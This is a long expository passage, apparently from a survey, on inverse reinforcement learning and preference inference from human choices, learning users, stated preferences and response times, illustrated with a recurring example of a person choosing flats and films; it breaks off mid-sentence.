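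*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports less encouraging results from simulations in which the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rationality. That mistake did far more damage than the differences between kinds of irrationality did when the observer knew which kind was present.

The bound helps little in Anna's case. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits best under the true model of the person, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They also calculate D at the person's true values, which the agent doesn't know. If the quiet flat is worth 1 more to Anna, the standard model predicts that she will pick the bright one 27% of the time, but she picks it 73% of the time. The agent doesn't see this large mismatch, because the model fits her choices perfectly at the wrong values he has inferred.

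Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between reward values. A difference in value of 0.01 is close to −0.01, but the two rank Anna's flats in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all courses of behaviour in the same order and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. By this measure, the Boltzmann rule gives no guarantee about the inferred reward function if behaviour can depart from the rule even very slightly. At beta = 1, Anna picks the bright flat 50.25% of the time if the difference is 0.01 and 49.75% of the time if it is −0.01, so a tiny disturbance in her choices can hide which flat she prefers.

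Such an error may be harmless, since at these values she loses only 0.01 by getting the wrong flat. But the agent cannot be sure the loss is that small, because under the scale confound a difference of 1 at beta = 0.01 would produce the same choices.

Skalse and Abate's result about discounting is more worrying. If the observer is wrong by any amount about how much less a person values later rewards, he can't guarantee an error below 0.5, at which point the inferred and true rewards have almost nothing to do with each other. Suppose he thinks Anna values next year's rewards at 0.90 of this year's, but she values them at 0.91. Consider a reward function that gives her an extra 900 for moving to the main road and takes away 1,000 when she leaves a year later. At 0.90, the two amounts cancel, so adding them doesn't change her choices and he can't rule them out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL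 and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this ambiguity, saying that behaviour identifies a reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". At 0.91, the two amounts leave her 10 worse off, which could outweigh everything else about the flat.

Mistakes about how the person's surroundings work cause the same problem. A wrong positive beta on its own never changes the ranking. These worst cases don't show that a typical error is large. An observer who assumes that Anna's rewards depend only on rent, light and quiet rules out odd payments of 900 and 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions might help, but the true reward function has to satisfy them.

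*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a recent positive result with a similar condition. The person need not pursue her true reward, as long as her behaviour fits one close to it. Acting on the learned reward in new environments then works about as well as her own behaviour would, apart from ordinary estimation error. If Anna's mistake about traffic is small enough to meet the condition, her recommendations would be about as good as her own judgement, but they would include that mistake.

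### Decisions with known odds

Richer choices can remove some of the ambiguity. Laidlaw and Russell's doctor, who treats a patient when a heart attack is likely enough, reveals more through borderline cases than through clear ones. If correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold for treating is

c = cost of needless treatment / (cost of needless treatment + cost of a missed heart attack).

A doctor who treats at 10% or above therefore acts as if a missed heart attack were nine times as bad as needless treatment. The observer learns this ratio but not how bad either mistake is in absolute terms. Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions the observer needs grows in proportion to the desired precision and shrinks as more patients fall near the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, finding the threshold to within one percentage point takes on the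 order of a hundred decisions.

The method can even work for doctors who make systematic mistakes, such as ignoring part of the medical record and using the best rule that the rest of it allows. If the observer knows which information the doctor ignores, he can still recover the exact ratio. If he doesn't know, he can recover it under a further condition on how smoothly the possible rules vary.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Laidlaw and Russell add assumptions that the theorem leaves out. They assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor applies the right costs to whatever information she uses. The agent could offer Anna flats with different chances of a new bus route outside and see at what point she switches to the quiet one. From that, he could infer how bad she *thinks* the buses would be relative to the benefit she expects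 from the light.

### Choosing what to choose from

Ordinary choices also aren't enough when temptation is involved. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), even unlimited data on an impatient person's behaviour are generally too ambiguous to determine what she should do under a different form of discounting. An adviser therefore generally can't work out from her current behaviour what she would choose if she were more patient.

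He may learn more from her choice of which options to have. In the usual theory, an extra option can't make anyone worse off, because she can ignore it. Yet people ask friends to hide the biscuits. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a theory of such choices in 2001. Each option has a value u and a temptation t, and a menu of options is worth

(largest u + t on the menu) − (largest t on the menu).

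Suppose a meal at a café has u = 3 and t = 0, and a doughnut has u = 1 and t = 1.5. The café alone is worth 3 and the doughnut alone is worth 1. With both on the menu she still picks the café, but resisting the doughnut reduces the menu's value by 1.5, to 1.5. If the doughnut's temptation were 4, she would give in and the menu would be worth 1. In either case she would rather have the café alone, and an observer who sees her pay to avoid the doughnut shop has evidence of temptation that he couldn't get from her meals.

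To read it this way, he has to assume that her earlier, calmer choice expresses her values and her later desire for the doughnut doesn't. That is a normative assumption, and someone who thinks she is needlessly strict with herself could reject it. He must also assume that she avoids the shop because of temptation rather than the queue. And she has to expect the temptation. If Anna asks the agent not to show her anything above her budget, he learns about a weakness she knows she has, but she won't ask him to leave out flats on main roads if she doesn't know that traffic will bother her.

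She may still suspect she could be wrong, which gives her a reason to want *more* options. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance she will hate the road, in which case leaving early would save her 2. A clause that lets her end the lease early is then worth 0.6 to her. Unless she is asking because she may change jobs, the agent can infer from her offer to pay for the clause that she has doubts about the flat, but not whether they are justified.

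## Inferring preferences from a person who is still learning them

So far, Anna's mistake about traffic has stayed the same however often she chose. In real life, she could learn from living on the main road for a winter, and her later choices would probably suit her better. An observer who understands how she learns might then recover values that her first choices could not have revealed. Researchers have mostly studied this with choices that people repeat often and can judge quickly, so films are a better example than flats.

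### Trying things out

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a person who explores a range of film genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. Suppose Anna does this on a streaming service. In her first month she watches five thrillers, five comedies and five documentaries, because she doesn't know which she prefers. Anyone who fits the Boltzmann rule to that month's choices will conclude that she likes all three genres equally.

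Exploration can also look like a strong liking. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022), a user picks the item with the highest score, which is her estimate of how much she will enjoy it plus a bonus that is larger the less she knows about it. Suppose Anna's bonus is 3 divided by the square root of the number of films she has seen in the genre. She has seen 36 thrillers and rates them 7 out of 10 on average, so thrillers score 7 + 0.5 = 7.5. She has seen one documentary, which she rated 5.5, so documentaries score 8.5 and she watches another. If she rates that one 5.5 too, documentaries still score 7.6, and she watches a third. If she also rates the third 5.5, documentaries score 7.2 and she goes back to thrillers.

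Anna thought thrillers were better by 1.5 the whole time. An observer who assumes her tastes are settled has to interpret her documentary choices as either a liking for documentaries or momentary noise. In the standard model, noise stays the same size throughout, but Anna explores early and picks whatever she knows least about, so these choices don't cancel out as the observer expects.

Many services learn only whether a user accepts or rejects a recommendation, not how much she enjoys it. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) model this situation in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*. The user has a range of plausible values for each kind of item, and rejects one only if its whole range lies below that of another. If Anna puts thrillers between 6 and 8, comedies between 5 and 9 and documentaries between 2 and 5, she will accept a comedy simply because comedies could still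 be her favourite. Her rejection of a documentary is more informative, because it shows that she already expects to like some other kind more.

Yao and colleagues prove that the service can still find her favourite, but it needs more recommendations. Cutting its chance of error from 10% to 1% takes roughly ten times as many recommendations when it observes only whether she accepts, compared with roughly twice as many if it could observe her enjoyment.

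### A robot that can overrule her

A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options that, like slot machines, pay out at unknown rates, and wants to earn as much as possible in total. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adds a robot that helps the person play.

Each round begins with Anna asking for a genre, based on the films she has seen so far and how much she liked them. The robot then chooses which genre to play, and it can overrule her. It sees what she asks for and what it plays, but never what she thought of a film. Anna watches the film, finds out whether she likes it, and asks again. The aim is to maximise her total enjoyment, or equivalently to minimise *regret*, which is how far that total falls short of what she would have got from her best genre every time.

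By contrast, the human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip game knew her values from the start. Later papers on such games, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), often make the same assumption.

If Anna knew her tastes and asked for her best genre more often than any other, the robot could play whatever she had asked for most, and its expected regret would stay below a fixed limit however many films she watched. The expected regret of someone learning alone must keep growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of films. A robot helping a learner has an even harder task, because it can't observe the enjoyment it is supposed to increase.

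Chan and colleagues nevertheless prove that the robot can help if Anna asks most often for the genre with the best average so far, which is a fairly weak condition. The robot usually plays her most frequent request. It also plays each of the other genres less and less often, but without ever stopping. These extra films eventually correct her estimates, and because they make up a shrinking share of the total, average regret falls to zero.

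What a person learns about her tastes depends on which options she tries and when. Suppose Anna knows that she enjoys half of all comedies but has never seen a documentary, though she would enjoy 70% of them. Her first documentary is one of the bad ones, so her average for documentaries is zero and she starts asking for comedies. A robot that assumes she knows her own tastes and plays her most frequent request can end up playing only comedies. She then never discovers that she would prefer documentaries, and continues to enjoy 50% of the films she watches instead of 70%. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot can get stuck this way with a learner who always asks for the best genre so far. Unlike momentary noise, this mistake persists because it prevents the experience that would correct it.

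### Fifty films with five kinds of learner

To measure this loss, Chan and colleagues simulated people who had four options and 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of either 1 or 0, and the rate at which it gave 1 could be anything from 0% to 100%. They trained a separate neural network to assist each kind of learner, and another to assist a person who already knew the rates and chose the best option except for occasional mistakes. The table below puts the results in terms of Anna's films, showing how many more good films out of 50 each learner got with a robot than without one.

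| How the simulated person learns | Robot with the right model of her | Robot that assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best genre so far, but a random one 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a genre after a good film, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each genre with the probability that it is the best, given her evidence | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours genres she is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
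| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five kinds of learner did worse with a robot that assumed their tastes were settled than with no robot. Such a robot also becomes overconfident early. For three of these kinds, an observer who assumed the learner knew the rates gave the true rates less weight after five choices than before seeing any.

A robot trained with the right model of how the person learns helped everyone except the near-optimal learner, who had almost nothing to gain. Chan and colleagues attribute her small loss to imperfect training of the robot. A wrong model was risky. The learner in the first row lost 0.60 when paired with a robot trained for someone who switches after every bad film. But a robot trained for the learner in the first row helped all four imperfect learners at least a little.

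### Better alone, harder to help

The person who switches genres after every bad film is a poor learner. She switches however many films she has already seen, so she spends a fixed share of her time on the wrong genres. Yet she benefited most from the robot. With its help, her regret averaged 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner.

The reason is that her requests reveal whether she liked the last film, which the robot can't observe directly. If it played a thriller and she asks for another, she liked it. If she asks for anything else, she didn't. The robot can therefore reconstruct her whole record of good and bad films, and choose as well as if it had known her opinions all along. A more careful learner, who does better by herself, bases each request on her entire history. She may well ask for another thriller after a bad one, so the robot can't tell from her request what she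 thought of the last film.

Chan and colleagues turn this into a general limit. If the robot is to play a wrong genre at most a fraction f of the time, Anna's requests must contain at least

(1 − f) × log₂(N) − 1

bits of information about which of the N genres is best, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With four genres and f at 10%, that is 0.8 bits. In the simulations, the more information a person's first five choices contained, the lower her regret with help (a correlation of −0.82).

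The impulsive learner's advantage depends on the robot being able to overrule her. In another version, the robot either picks a film itself or lets Anna pick, and must then play her choice. Impulsive requests now lead to bad films, so they are less useful. In this version, the trained robots usually played each genre for a while so that she could get to know it, then let her choose and observed her choices, and finally played her apparent favourite. Robots that assumed she already knew her tastes skipped the first stage.

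Lawrence Chan has since criticised the paper himself. He still thinks that people often learn their preferences only by experience, and that a robot can do lasting damage by ignoring this. But he worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, and he considers the result about impulsive learners fairly obvious. He would have liked a test with real human data, even in a toy problem. He also points out that training the robots as black boxes avoids the question of how to build a model of human learning into a practical method. This seems fair, since the robots in the middle column had exact information about how each person learned, which nobody has about Anna.

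### When a learner reveals more

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, were surprised to find several simulated cases in which an observer can infer more about the preferences of a person who is still learning them than of someone who already knows them.

Their simplest case has two actions, which could be two buttons on a machine. One usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but with some probability the machine swaps them. If it swaps them half the time, the buttons are equivalent, so someone who knows this has no reason to favour either, and we can't learn from her presses which fruit she likes.

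A learner doesn't know that her choice of button has no effect on what she gets. She presses one, gets an apple, and credits or blames the button. Suppose she then values that button 1 more than the other if she likes apples, and 1 less if she dislikes them. At beta = 1, she presses it again 73% of the time if she likes apples and 27% of the time if she dislikes them. An observer who saw the apple can therefore learn about her taste from her next press, but only because she wrongly concluded that the button mattered. When the buttons reliably determine the outcome, a person who understands them reveals more about her taste than a learner does.

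Giles and Chan found the same pattern in larger problems. In one, four different reward functions lead a settled person to behave identically, so the observer couldn't tell from her behaviour which one she had. But at beta = 5, he became practically certain of a learner's reward function after watching 500 attempts. In randomly generated problems, he usually got less information from a single attempt by a learner than from one by a settled person, but more from the whole series. A settled person keeps repeating roughly the same best course of action, while a learner's changes of behaviour show how she reacted to everything she tried before settling. In a small grid world, the learner was more informative when choices were noisy, and the settled person was more informative when they weren't.

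All this requires the observer to know that the person is still learning. In the grid world, he started with 25 possible reward functions, giving each a probability of 4%. When he wrongly assumed that her behaviour was settled, watching 181 attempts barely raised the probability he gave the true one. Mistaking a settled person for a learner was about as bad. Smaller mistakes mattered less. An observer who knew that the person was learning but had a setting of her learning rule somewhat wrong could still give the true reward function a probability of 20% or more.

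The early attempts misled the observer most when he ignored the fact that the person was still learning. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before researchers record their demonstrations. But an observer with a good model of learning would lose some of the most useful data if the practice went unrecorded.

### Two definitions of a learner

These results come from particular simulated people, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an observer can learn about the rewards from anyone who fits one of two broad definitions. In the basic version, each genre gives Anna a fixed amount of enjoyment, which she discovers by watching it, and the observer sees only her choices.

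A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret disappears in the long run. If r is the enjoyment a genre gives, her regret after T films is

T × r(best genre) − [r(film 1) + r(film 2) + … + r(film T)],

and this total divided by T has to go to zero. The definition doesn't say how she learns, only that in the end she does about as well as if she had watched her best genre every time.

The other learner follows the Boltzmann rule, but applies it to her current estimates of the rewards, which must converge. Her largest error across the genres is measured at each film, and the sum of these errors over T films must grow more slowly than T, so that their average goes to zero.

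These learners end up behaving differently. Suppose thrillers are worth 2 to Anna, comedies 1 and documentaries 0. If she is a Boltzmann learner with beta = 1, she still picks thrillers only 67% of the time, comedies 24% and documentaries 9%, even once her estimates are perfect. She keeps losing an average of about 0.42 per film compared with always picking thrillers, so she isn't a no-regret learner. However, her lapses help the observer infer her preferences.

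The paper measures his success in three ways: by how well he infers her best option, the probabilities with which someone with her true rewards would choose each option under the Boltzmann rule, or the rewards themselves.

| What the observer tries to recover | From a no-regret learner | From a converging Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that her rewards imply | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
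| The size of the rewards | Impossible in general | Possible, by averaging |

### The same favourite, different tastes

An observer can easily find a no-regret learner's best option by assuming that whatever she chose last is her favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total loss is at most her regret plus 1, because he repeats her mistakes one choice later.

He can't get much further than that. Suppose Anna picks a thriller on the first evening and never watches anything else. Her enjoyment of the three genres might be either of these:

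| | Thrillers | Comedies | Documentaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna likes comedies nearly as much | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Anna likes documentaries nearly as much | 10 | 2 | 9 |

She has no regret in either case, and her choices are identical. If the observer guesses 5.5 for both comedies and documentaries, he is wrong by 3.5 whichever row is true, and any other guess does worse in at least one row. Watching her choose thrillers for ten years wouldn't help him. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an even more extreme pair of cases in their proof, in which either all the options are equally good or only the chosen one has any value.

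This doesn't matter while the service has thrillers to show her. If it loses the rights to them, it has no basis for choosing what to recommend instead. Economists had met a similar limit in auctions. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) infers how much advertisers value a click from their bids, assuming only that they have little regret. The result is a set of values compatible with the bids rather than a single value.

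### Averaging over a learner's choices

The observer can count how often a Boltzmann learner has picked each genre and find the values that would produce those shares, as the analyst did with Anna's picks from a hundred pairs of flats.

Anna's early ignorance distorts the shares less as she chooses more films. Suppose she picks evenly among the three genres for her first 30 films and then knows their true values of 2, 1 and 0. The true difference between thrillers and comedies is 1, but her expected shares imply 0.55 after 60 films, 0.91 after 300 and 0.99 after 3,000.

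The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove has, roughly, the form

error after t films ≤ (1/κ) × [(2/beta) × sampling error + Anna's average error so far],

where κ is about the share of the genre she picks least. The sampling error reflects how well the observer knows the choice probabilities behind her picks, and it shrinks roughly with the square root of t. The other term reflects how well she has known herself. If κ is 9%, as for Anna's documentaries, both errors count about elevenfold. The guarantee also starts only once she has tried every genre, which could take years with a real catalogue, and it requires the observer to know beta.

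An observer who recovers the rewards also knows the best option, but the two entries marked as conjectures concern a stronger guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method keeps the error in the choice probabilities, summed over T films, within a constant times beta × √(number of options × T). Unlike the averaging bound, this bound wouldn't get worse when Anna rarely picks some genre. For people who move between situations, they conjecture a similar bound that also grows with the number of situations. They show that a method with this property would also find the best option. They leave open whether their results hold when enjoyment varies from one thriller to the next, as it surely does.

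### Reading the moment she gives up on a genre

Most people try more than one genre as they learn what they like. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that an observer can recover the size of the rewards from some no-regret learners if the observer knows their exploration rule.

One such rule is elimination. Anna watches the genres in turn and drops one when its average rating falls below the best genre's by more than her remaining uncertainty. That uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of films she has seen in each genre, so the gap must be about as large as her uncertainty when she drops a genre. If she drops documentaries after 10 films of each genre and comedies after 40, comedies are about half as far below thrillers as documentaries are. The observer can infer this ratio without seeing any ratings. If he also knows how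 cautious she is, he can work out the size of each gap.

This is consistent with the impossibility result, which covers every no-regret learner, including one who happens to commit to the right genre immediately. Exploring isn't enough either. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who picks at random for a fixed period and then stays with the genre that has done best. The length of her trial period doesn't depend on what she felt, so we can't use it to infer how much worse the other genres were.

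They also prove that if the learner tried an option n times, no method can estimate its value with an error much below 1/√n. Quick learners' preferences are therefore hard to infer, for much the same reason as those of Chan's careful learners. The values of the worst options are especially hard to estimate because people abandon those options soonest.

Other researchers infer the learner's beliefs instead of the true rewards. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) infers how a decision-maker's beliefs change over time from what she does while learning. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, recover how much worse a learner thinks each option is than the best one. They find that the calculation becomes unstable as her choices concentrate on one option. The Boltzmann rule has the same weakness. With two genres and beta = 1, raising the share of thrillers among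 her choices from 50% to 51% changes the inferred difference in value by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70.

### What if experience doesn't teach her?

An observer who wants to infer Anna's values from her beliefs has to assume that her beliefs are becoming more accurate. Chan and colleagues, Giles and Chan, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues all assume that a fixed reward exists and that the person receives reliable feedback about it. They vary how the person uses that feedback.

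Suppose instead that Anna only watches documentaries late at night, when she is tired, and enjoys them 2 less than she would at any other time. If she attributes this to the films, the sampling error in the bound above still shrinks, but her own average error approaches 2. The observer ends up with a very precise estimate of a mistaken belief, as with a persistent error. The same could happen on the main road. If Anna sleeps badly all winter and blames her job, she learns nothing about traffic from the experience.

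Feedback about flats is also slow. She might live in ten in her whole life, and most of the guarantees here only become useful after many rounds. A letting agent can't make her live in a basement flat for a few months to find out whether she likes it, as Chan's robot would have someone watch a documentary.

Her tastes may also change, sometimes because of the choices she makes, as a later section discusses. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies to her for a hundred films, and comedies are worth 1 more for the next hundred. At beta = 1, she picks about 73 thrillers in the first hundred and 27 in the second. If the observer averages over all two hundred choices, the two genres have equal shares, and the observer wrongly concludes that she is indifferent.

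If she judges a documentary by comparing it with what she saw the night before, documentaries may have no single value for her to discover. Her choices could still settle into steady proportions, and the averaging formula would turn those into a number. An observer can catch some of these problems, such as a changing taste, by checking whether his estimates keep moving as she watches more films. This check would not reveal a bias that is the same every evening.

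## Combining choices with statements, response times and confidence

Observing more of Anna's choices can't correct an error she makes every time, so the letting agent might also ask her what she wants, time her decisions, or ask how sure she is. This extra evidence helps him more if its errors have different causes from the errors in her choices.

### Two measurements of one value

Suppose the agent wants to know how much a month a quiet bedroom is worth to Anna. Her choices between listings suggest £60, with a typical error of £30. When he asks her, she says £100, and he knows from earlier clients that such answers have a typical error of £60.

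If the two errors are independent and average out to zero, he should weight each measurement by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error:

estimate = (x1/s1² + x2/s2²) / (1/s1² + 1/s2²).

Here x1 and x2 are the measurements, and s1 and s2 are their typical errors. Anna's choices are four times as precise as her answer, so they get 80% of the weight and the estimate is £68. Its error variance is 1/(1/s1² + 1/s2²), which makes the typical error about £27. Although her answer is imprecise, including it makes the estimate slightly more precise than using her choices alone. If clients generally overstate what they would pay, he should scale her answer down before averaging.

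### Errors with a common source

Now suppose the two measurements have the same error variance, s², and their errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

(s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s² × (1 + r)/2.

With independent errors, averaging leaves 50% of the variance. At r = 0.8 it leaves 90%, so the second measurement is hardly worth having.

A mistaken self-image makes the errors correlate because Anna relies on it both when she chooses and when she answers. If she thinks of herself as someone who can sleep through anything, she will pick flats on main roads and also say that she doesn't mind noise. Each measurement has a shared error, with variance S, and a separate one, with variance N. The correlation is S/(S + N), and the average of n measurements has an error variance of S + N/n. If S is 4 and N is 1, the correlation is 0.8. Adding one question to a single choice reduces the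 error variance from 5 to 4.5, and adding a hundred can't bring it below 4.

The shared error cancels out when the agent subtracts her answer from her choices, so he can't detect it by comparing the two. Close agreement shows only that N is small. The accurate reports that Morris and colleagues found are therefore compatible with any value of S. To estimate S, he needs other evidence, such as what earlier clients thought of their flats after a year.

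If he ignores the correlation, his estimate can be worse than if he hadn't asked her. Suppose the errors behind the £60 and the £100 have a correlation of 0.8. He believes the weighted average of £68 has a typical error of £27, but the error is actually about £34. Using her choices alone would give £30. At a correlation of 0.5, he should give her answer no weight at all. Above that, the best weight is negative, because an answer far above £60 suggests that the shared error has raised both numbers. At 0.8, the best estimate is £47, which is below both measurements. He would need to know the correlation quite accurately before relying on that figure.

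### Fitting choices and survey answers together

Economists often combine revealed and stated preferences by fitting one choice model to both. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed this approach for travel demand in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). In its simplest form, people give each attribute the same weight in real and hypothetical choices, but the amount of noise differs. If d is the difference in value that the weights imply between two flats, then

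real choices: P(bright) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))
survey choices: P(bright) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × d)).

The analyst looks for the weights and the λ that make the combined data most probable. If λ is 0.5, survey answers follow the values less closely than real-life choices do. When the bright option's value is higher by 2, people pick it 88% of the time in real life and 73% of the time in the survey.

Signed leases and survey answers each make up for a weakness in the other. Bright flats usually cost more, so an analyst who sees only leases may struggle to separate the effect of light from that of rent. A survey can help separate the two by offering people a bright flat at a low rent. Leases show how people behave when they have to pay, so the analyst can use them to correct the survey's overall level. Analysts often add a separate constant to the survey model to absorb habits such as favouring whichever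 option the survey presents as new.

In 1993 Joffre Louviere and Jordan Swait published a test of whether the two sources share the same weights. The analyst fits the data once with common weights and once with separate ones. If separate weights fit much better, the sources differ in more than their noise. Anna's data would probably pass this test if the same mistaken self-image lay behind both her lease and her answers. If her data failed, the agent would know something was wrong but would still have to decide which source to believe.

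### A sentence, a push and an off switch

Joint estimation works most easily when the survey asks for choices too. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to interpret many other kinds of behaviour as choices, including pushing a robot away and turning it off. For each kind, the designer must specify which options the person had, even if nobody listed them, and what the robot would do under each. The designer then applies the Boltzmann rule:

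P(option | R) ∝ exp(beta × the reward, under R, of what the robot would then do).

When someone switches a robot off instead of leaving it running, the robot should infer that its next action would have had a low reward. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, a doctoral thesis by Milli (2022), develops this idea and gives the example of shoes lined up at a front door. Somebody took the trouble to line them up instead of leaving them in a heap, so a robot can learn something about the household's wishes without seeing anyone act.

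Anna's requests work in the same way. Suppose half the flats on the agent's list are on main roads, and their extra light is worth 2 to her. He thinks it equally likely that traffic lowers a flat's value to her by 4 or not at all. If she asks him to leave out main roads, the average value of the list rises by 1 if traffic bothers her and falls by 1 if it doesn't. At beta = 1, she would therefore make the request with probability 73% in the first case and 27% in the second. He should then be 73% sure that traffic bothers her if she makes the request, and only 27% sure if she has the chance to make it but doesn't.

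Once every kind of feedback has a probability of this form, the observer can multiply the probabilities. Milli did this for a simulated robot that learned from physical corrections, comparisons between courses of action, and a designer's approximate reward functions. In another experiment, the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, when it knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The kind of feedback the person chooses can also be informative. She might nudge a clumsy robot to correct it, but switch it off immediately if it is about to do something disastrous.

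People may also exaggerate to teach. Milli proves that, in a broad class of games where a person and a robot share a goal, it is safer to assume that the person is simply pursuing the reward than that she is teaching. Experiments with human data supported this, and the teaching assumption proved fragile.

The formula still assumes that R guides every kind of behaviour. If Anna is wrong about traffic, her picks, requests and silences will all follow from the same mistaken belief. The agent will then be overconfident if he multiplies their probabilities as if they were separate evidence about her values. As with repeated picks, a 30% chance of a persistent error limits his confidence to 70%, however many kinds of feedback he combines.

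### When engagement and stated wishes diverge

Some people say they want to spend less time on a social media feed and then scroll for an hour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model such a user as having both impulsive preferences, which concern only the next item, and forward-looking preferences, which represent what she wants on reflection. She keeps scrolling whenever the next item appeals to her impulsive preferences, even if her forward-looking preferences favor stopping.

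Suppose Anna's reflective side always wants to stop, and each post has a 90% chance of appealing to her impulsive side. She then reads an average of nine posts before reaching one that doesn't appeal to it. If the chance rises to 98%, she reads an average of 49. Someone who values every post on reflection might also read 49, so the platform can't tell from session length whether it is serving its user well. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform sincerely wants to make its users better off, so the mistake comes from how it interprets their behaviour.

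In their model, more engagement can raise users' welfare if it comes from better posts, but lower it if it comes from more compulsive ones. Engagement may climb steadily until the user abruptly quits, because her reflective side can still decide not to open the app. Deleting the app is therefore much better evidence of what she wants on reflection than an hour of scrolling.

People's choices between menus, or sets of available options, can supply similar evidence before anyone quits. Ten kinds of content make 1,023 possible menus, too many for a platform to ask about every pair. Milli's method learns a person's ranking of menus over n items from a number of comparisons that grows roughly as n² log n, or n log n if an approximate ranking is enough. Like any inference from menus, it works only for temptations the person anticipates.

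### Anchoring a hidden value on Twitter

Milli also studied a harder version of the problem on Twitter (now X), where users like, click, share and reply for many reasons that nobody can fully model. Her approach treats a post's value to the user as a hidden variable and the user's actions as noisy signs of it. Actions alone can't determine whether the hidden variable is value or something else, such as outrage, which also leads people to click and reply.

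An explicit response such as "don't show me this" is the anchor. Few people use it, but those who do almost certainly don't value the post. The platform can then look at what else people did with the posts they rejected to learn how they behave when they don't value something.

Suppose users open 40% of the posts they reject and like 2% of them. Across all posts, they open 40% and like 10%. If the rejected posts are typical of posts without value, opening a post is no evidence of value. If half of all posts have value, users must like 18% of those for the overall rate to be 10%. A like therefore raises the probability that a post has value from 50% to 90%. The platform can use relatively rare rejections in this way to interpret millions of likes.

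This calculation requires knowing the share of posts that have value, and it requires people to reject a representative sample of the posts that don't. If they reject offensive posts but not the dull ones that take up their evenings, the platform will learn to avoid offence but may keep serving the dull posts. Milli implemented the full model with data from millions of users and judged qualitatively whether the results matched a sensible notion of value. She describes the anchor as a rationality assumption about one strong signal. This is a more modest normative assumption than treating every click as a considered choice, though users may still reject posts that would have benefited them.

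### How long a choice takes

A platform can record how long people take to choose without asking them anything. Psychologists commonly explain these response times with the diffusion model. In this model, evidence builds up in Anna's mind while she compares the bright flat with the quiet one. The evidence starts at 0 and drifts at a rate v, the difference in value between the flats, while random noise pushes it up and down. She picks the bright flat if the evidence reaches a and the quiet flat if it reaches −a. A larger a makes her more cautious, so she takes longer and errs less.

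*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) sets out the resulting formulas:

P(bright) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))
mean choice = tanh(av)
mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av),

where bright counts as +1 and quiet as −1, and tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape. The first line is the Boltzmann rule with beta = 2a. When v is 0, the mean time is a². Otherwise, dividing the second line by the third gives

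mean choice / mean time = v/a.

If Anna chooses consistently and quickly, the ratio is large and so is the difference in value.

Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. At a = 1, Anna picks the bright flat 98.2% of the time if the drift is 2 and 99.8% if it is 3. Over a hundred choices, that means picking the quiet flat one or two more times at the lower drift, which could easily be luck. But her mean response times are 0.48 and 0.33, with a typical sampling error of only about 0.03 over the same hundred choices, so the agent could probably tell the two cases apart.

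He can also distinguish how much Anna cares from how cautious she is, which he couldn't do from choices alone. If the drift is 3 and a is 0.5, Anna picks the bright flat 95% of the time. She does the same if the drift is 1 and a is 1.5, but takes nine times as long on average. This assumes the noise in her evidence is the same size in both cases. If Ben's evidence is noisier than Anna's, the agent still can't compare how much they care.

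### Inferring a preference without knowing the noise

The diffusion model relies on strong assumptions about how people decide. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can help reveal preferences under much weaker assumptions. The paper starts from the fact that choosing an option most of the time doesn't reveal a preference for it unless the analyst assumes something about the noise in the choices.

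Suppose Anna's feelings vary from day to day. On 60% of days the bright flat seems better by 1, and on the other 40% the quiet flat seems better by 3. She picks the bright flat on most days, but on average she values the quiet one more, by 0.6. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise, as in the Boltzmann rule, would wrongly conclude that she values the bright flat more.

Her speed can reveal the asymmetry, because people usually decide faster when the difference seems larger. Anna would pick the quiet flat quickly and the bright one slowly. Let p be the share of bright picks, and let F(t) be the share of picks of a given flat that she makes within time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she prefers the bright flat, or is at least indifferent, if

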